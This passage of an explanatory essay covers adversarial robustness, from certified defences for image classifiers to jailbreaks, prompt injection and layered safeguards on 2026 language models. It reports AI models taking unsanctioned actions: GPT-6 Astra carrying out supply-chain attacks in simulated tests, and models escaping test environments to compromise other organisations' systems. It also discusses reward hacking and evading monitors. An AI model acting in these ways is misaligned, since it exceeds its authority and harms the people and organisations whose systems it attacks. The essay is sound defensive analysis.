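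One well-known method is randomized smoothing, by Cohen and colleagues (2019), which RobustBench cites as an example of a defense with provable guarantees. It takes an ordinary classifier and runs it on many noisy copies of the image, with the noise for each pixel value drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation σ. The final answer is the class that comes up most often. Suppose the winning class comes up with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB. The answer then stays the same for every change to the image with an ℓ2 distance below

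R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds cover mostly the same pictures, so the probabilities can't change much. At worst, Φ⁻¹(pA) falls by r/σ and Φ⁻¹(pB) rises by r/σ. The winning class stays ahead as long as

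Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ

and solving this for r gives the formula for R.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A change of size 0.3 could reduce the winner's probability from 90% to 75% and raise the runner-up's from 10% to 25%, but the answer would stay the same. A change of size 0.64 could make the two probabilities equal.

The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it ends the cycle of attack and defense within that radius. The defender has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high confidence but not certainty. It guarantees only that the answer won't change, so a wrong answer can be certified too. Certified accuracy therefore counts only answers that are both correct and certified.

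The certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius, and the radius is small. A distance of 0.64, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, changes each value by about 3 brightness levels. The standard budget of 8 levels per value permits an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. To cover that distance with the same noise, the winning class would have to come up more than 99.97% of the time. More noise would increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also hides the picture and causes more mistakes. A slight rotation, which hardly matters to a person, can move an image well outside the radius. Even a perfect certificate would therefore not make a model secure in general. *Position* states in its full title that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

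RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list identifies one model with a proof of robustness at the standard budget, obtained by a method other than smoothing. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so a better attack could lower the measured score by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. It dates from 2020, and the list mainly ranks tested defenses, so better certificates may now be available. Around 2022, Carlini said that certified robustness on ImageNet, a much harder dataset, was the result that had surprised him most.

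### Is the target artificial?

The standard assumptions about the attacker are odd. The attacker knows every weight in the model and can change every pixel, but never by more than 8 levels. A real attacker might put a sticker on a road sign or send a different picture. Carlini raises much of this objection himself. He says nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole, and he asks on one slide, "Who even is the adversary here?" He also suggests that the field may have chosen too hard a problem.

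He still thinks the failure matters, because a five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole and some nine thousand papers have not produced a model that does so reliably under attack. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Slightly altered photographs are among the inputs an opponent might choose, so a system that fails on them cannot meet the wider goal of behaving correctly on every such input. Invalid images weaken the argument only a little, since they account for a minority of the record-holding model's errors.

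Carlini adds that worst-case tests are useful even without an attacker, because if someone trying to cause a failure can't, the failure won't happen by chance either. But a model with poor robust accuracy may still be dependable in ordinary use, because random noise rarely causes the errors that gradient-based attacks do.

Some security goals also don't require robustness to small perturbations. A company may only need to stop attackers who cannot see the model's weights and who pay for each attempt. Its model could have many adversarial examples that such attackers would never find. Athalye and colleagues accept threat models in which the weights are secret, provided the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. In 2020 Carlini urged conferences to accept more papers on restricted attackers, and in his later slides he says of practical attacks that "we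 still have a chance". The 2018 and 2020 studies tested only claims of white-box robustness, so they provide little evidence about how hard these narrower problems are.

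## What does the record imply for the safety of advanced AI?

A safety measure needs worst-case robustness when a person or process will search for inputs that make it fail. Several of the measures developers apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots, face this kind of search.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Users can reword a request as often as they like, so a model that refuses most versions may still answer one. Models that act on a person's behalf also have to ignore instructions in the material they read. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email or a web page that make the model act against its user's intent.

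Training can find a model's mistakes even without an attacker. Engineers often train a reward model, a network that scores answers roughly as people would, and then train another model to produce answers that score well. The second model's training searches for high scores, so it can find answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Suppose one random answer in 10,000 is bad but gets a top score. The chance of finding at least one such answer is about 0.1% among ten random answers and more than 99.99% among 100,000. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger search is more likely to find its mistakes. A classifier that monitors another system has the same problem if that system's training rewards evading it.

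### Carlini's warning

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini offered the history of image classifiers as a "cautionary tale" to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He advised them to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem, one that nobody can solve without also solving adversarial examples. If a safety plan works only when a learned classifier is right on every input an opponent might choose, carrying it out is at least as hard as solving that problem.

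The logic is sound, but it applies only to plans that contain the harder problem. A plan that tolerates occasional failures, or that gives an attacker only a few tries, may not contain it. A plan that depends on solving an unsolved problem could still work, since the record doesn't show that robustness is impossible.

Carlini extends his point about chance failures to alignment, arguing that if someone tries to make a model deceive its user and fails, the model won't do so by chance. This argument holds only if the attacker is competent, and many of the people who tested image defenses were not. The attacker must also be trying to cause the failure the developers worry about.

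OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates the second condition. OpenAI describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated cybersecurity tests. (A supply-chain attack compromises software or services that the real target relies on.) The prompts asked only for the test to be completed. AISI switched off Astra's cybersecurity classifiers to see what the model would attempt, so the rates don't describe the deployed product. Still, a model can become more resistant to jailbreaks while also becoming more likely to take unsanctioned actions on its own.

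A successful attack doesn't show that the same failure will happen by accident, since random noise rarely produces adversarial examples. But random noise is a poor guide to accidents in a system that optimizes against a reward model, because optimization pushes the system toward outputs that the reward model overrates.

### Have the models learned the wrong thing?

Some alignment researchers see adversarial examples as a sign that models learn something other than what their developers intended. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label "cat", even one that a person wouldn't recognize as part of a cat. Researchers have reproduced adversarial examples in a toy problem, where a network had to classify points by which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres they came from. The network made no errors on ten million random points. But the boundary it had learned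 was a stretched shape that crossed one sphere or the other along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres.

If this view is right, adversarial training may only make a model less sensitive to certain changes, without teaching it what a cat is. The training also depends on someone knowing which changes the attacker may make and what the right answers are. People usually know both for small changes to photographs, but they may know neither for an elaborate plan proposed by a system more capable than they are.

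Adversarial examples are only limited evidence that a model has learned the wrong concept or has a bad goal. A model could have learned roughly the right concept and still make errors near the concept's boundary. Very large vision models rely on shape more than earlier models did, which makes them more like people, but they still have adversarial examples. A misclassified photograph also doesn't show that a model has a goal, let alone a bad one.

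Fragility can also help people who test AI systems. Carlini was surprised that gradient descent finds a classifier's flaws almost automatically, while people have to find bugs in compiled software one by one. If a model concealed a dangerous ability, testers with access to its weights could search for inputs that expose it. A model that resisted every manipulation would be harder to examine. However, thieves who stole the weights could run the same search. The search is also harder when the inputs are text.

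### Why language models are harder to secure

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move from image classifiers to language models has made robustness harder to define, achieve and measure. Carlini and Tramèr are among the coauthors.

A successful attack is harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 and the classifier gives the wrong label, and a computer can check both conditions. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expertise have trouble judging whether instructions for a bomb would work. The limit on pixel changes ensures that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Language models need no similar limit because they should never give bomb instructions, whatever the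 input, so researchers let the attacker write anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model. This would be uninformative for an image classifier, because anyone can retrain one to give wrong labels.

Solutions are harder to find for language models than for image classifiers because text is made of separate units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can follow the gradient by changing pixel values in small steps, which isn't possible with tokens. Automated attacks on image classifiers found worse cases than people could, and defenders could train against them. For language models, Rando and colleagues report that the best attacks often came from human experts, which leaves defenders to train mainly on attacks they already know about.

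Language models are also harder to evaluate than image classifiers. Anyone can count a public classifier's errors on a fixed set of photographs, but researchers usually use a second language model to judge whether the first one's answer is harmful. A defense that ran the same judge internally and blocked whatever it flagged would get a perfect score, even if it let through every harmful answer the judge missed. Companies also change their models without notice, so an outsider may not be able to repeat an earlier test.

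Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They add that researchers have lost a warning sign they had in image tests, where the failure of an unlimited attack suggested that the test was flawed. Even an unlimited attack on a language model could fail unless people put considerable work into it, so a failure was weak evidence about whether the test was sound.

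Part of this argument is out of date because automated attacks have improved. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, against the best-defended systems. In *Claudini*, AI agents also designed better white-box attacks. Stronger automated attacks make proper tests more practical, but they don't settle what counts as harm or who should judge it.

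### Reasons for optimism

The old pattern repeated with language models. In 2025 a team that included Carlini bypassed twelve recent defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although attacks had success rates near zero in most of the defenses' original evaluations.

Language models could still be easier to defend than image classifiers, because text has far fewer dimensions than an image. Carlini said in his talk that this "might make things a lot easier", since an image classifier may take a million continuous numbers, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each from about 100,000 options. That still allows 10^5000 possible prompts, more than the 10^3780 permitted versions of a small photograph, so nobody can check them all. He was more concerned about testing defenses. He could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do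 this for a language model.

A language model's task may also be simpler. A classifier has to label a picture of guacamole correctly, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that people can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. There is therefore no fixed list of forbidden outputs for a filter to learn. Some researchers instead try to detect unwanted behavior in a model's internal activity, but similar detectors for adversarial images failed, and attackers have already bypassed some of the new ones.

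Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they distinguish preventing average-case failures from worst-case security, which they say has barely improved. A model that refuses 99.9% of attempts will stop nearly every casual user, but if the remaining 0.1% includes a method that works reliably, one person can find it and others can copy it.

Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make a model more secure. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks on them succeeded, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097). The effort a company put into its safeguards appeared to matter much more.

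### Deployed safeguards in 2026

Companies now combine several safeguards, an approach called defense in depth. OpenAI, for example, uses trained refusals, classifiers that check for misuse, and later analysis to detect and disrupt attackers. But an attacker can design a single input to pass every layer, so the layers may not fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only one in a thousand if their failures were independent, and may miss many more if they aren't.

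Layered defenses have made attacks take more work. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but when it compared two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the older one and more than 7 hours to break the newer one. The gains were largest for biological misuse. They were much smaller for models whose weights are public, because users can remove the refusals and switch off the monitoring.

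Anthropic's Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, is one such system. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for dangerous requests and answers. When they block a request, a weaker model replies instead. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

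Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 12) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range of dangerous abilities, from narrow ones, which get specific information in specific circumstances. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, that nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5, and that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any company. Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken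 Within Days* (2026), writing that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

Both accounts can be true because they apply different tests. By the standard used for image defenses, a narrow jailbreak would not count as a break, because Anthropic had not claimed to stop them all. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale that moves further from that standard. The scale is a reasonable measure of danger but not of robustness, because a jailbreak scores zero if it adds nothing to what attackers can already do with other tools, however easily it gets past the safeguards.

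The government lifted the order on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, a figure also quoted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). But the broken image defenses showed that blocking a known attack is easier than blocking new ones. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, and such wide safety margins can be hard to sustain. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

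An outside comparison supports the claim that layers of defense raise the cost of an attack. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts that cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

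These figures assume a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit, and FAR.AI warns that an expert could do much better. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that somebody has found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI took only six hours to develop one for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. Rando and colleagues describe this problem, in which layered and changing systems protect users but are hard for outsiders to test.

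The 2018 study did not count slowing an attack as a success for image defenses. Slowing attacks is still useful to a company that runs its own model, because the company can watch for repeated attempts, ban accounts and fix what it finds. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can also give society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widespread. But a cost of $14,000 would not deter a government or a well-funded criminal group, and better automated attacks could lower it.

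### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Another approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to limit the damage it can then do. This follows Carlini's advice to choose a problem that doesn't contain adversarial examples.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to forward a plumber's invoice to an accountant. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a plan: find the email, extract the invoice, and send it to the accountant. Ordinary software carries out the plan. A second model reads the plumber's email, but it can only extract the invoice and cannot send anything. Hidden instructions in the email to send the whole mailbox to a stranger may fool the second model, but no step in the plan sends the mailbox anywhere. The protection comes from ordinary software, which engineers can inspect, and does not depend on the model recognizing the attack.

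The design has gaps. A malicious email could still get the assistant to forward a fake invoice with the attacker's bank details. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, an attacker who wrote the email controls the plan. Limits on actions also do little against jailbreaks that extract dangerous information, because the answer itself is harmful.

Containment can also fail, especially when the model is good at hacking. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 scientists cite incidents in which AI models escaped poorly secured test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. They recommend that organizations keep models with strong hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default, at least at first. If a model needs a connection, they say, the actions it is permitted should depend on how predictable its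 behavior is. They also say that both alignment and containment must improve.
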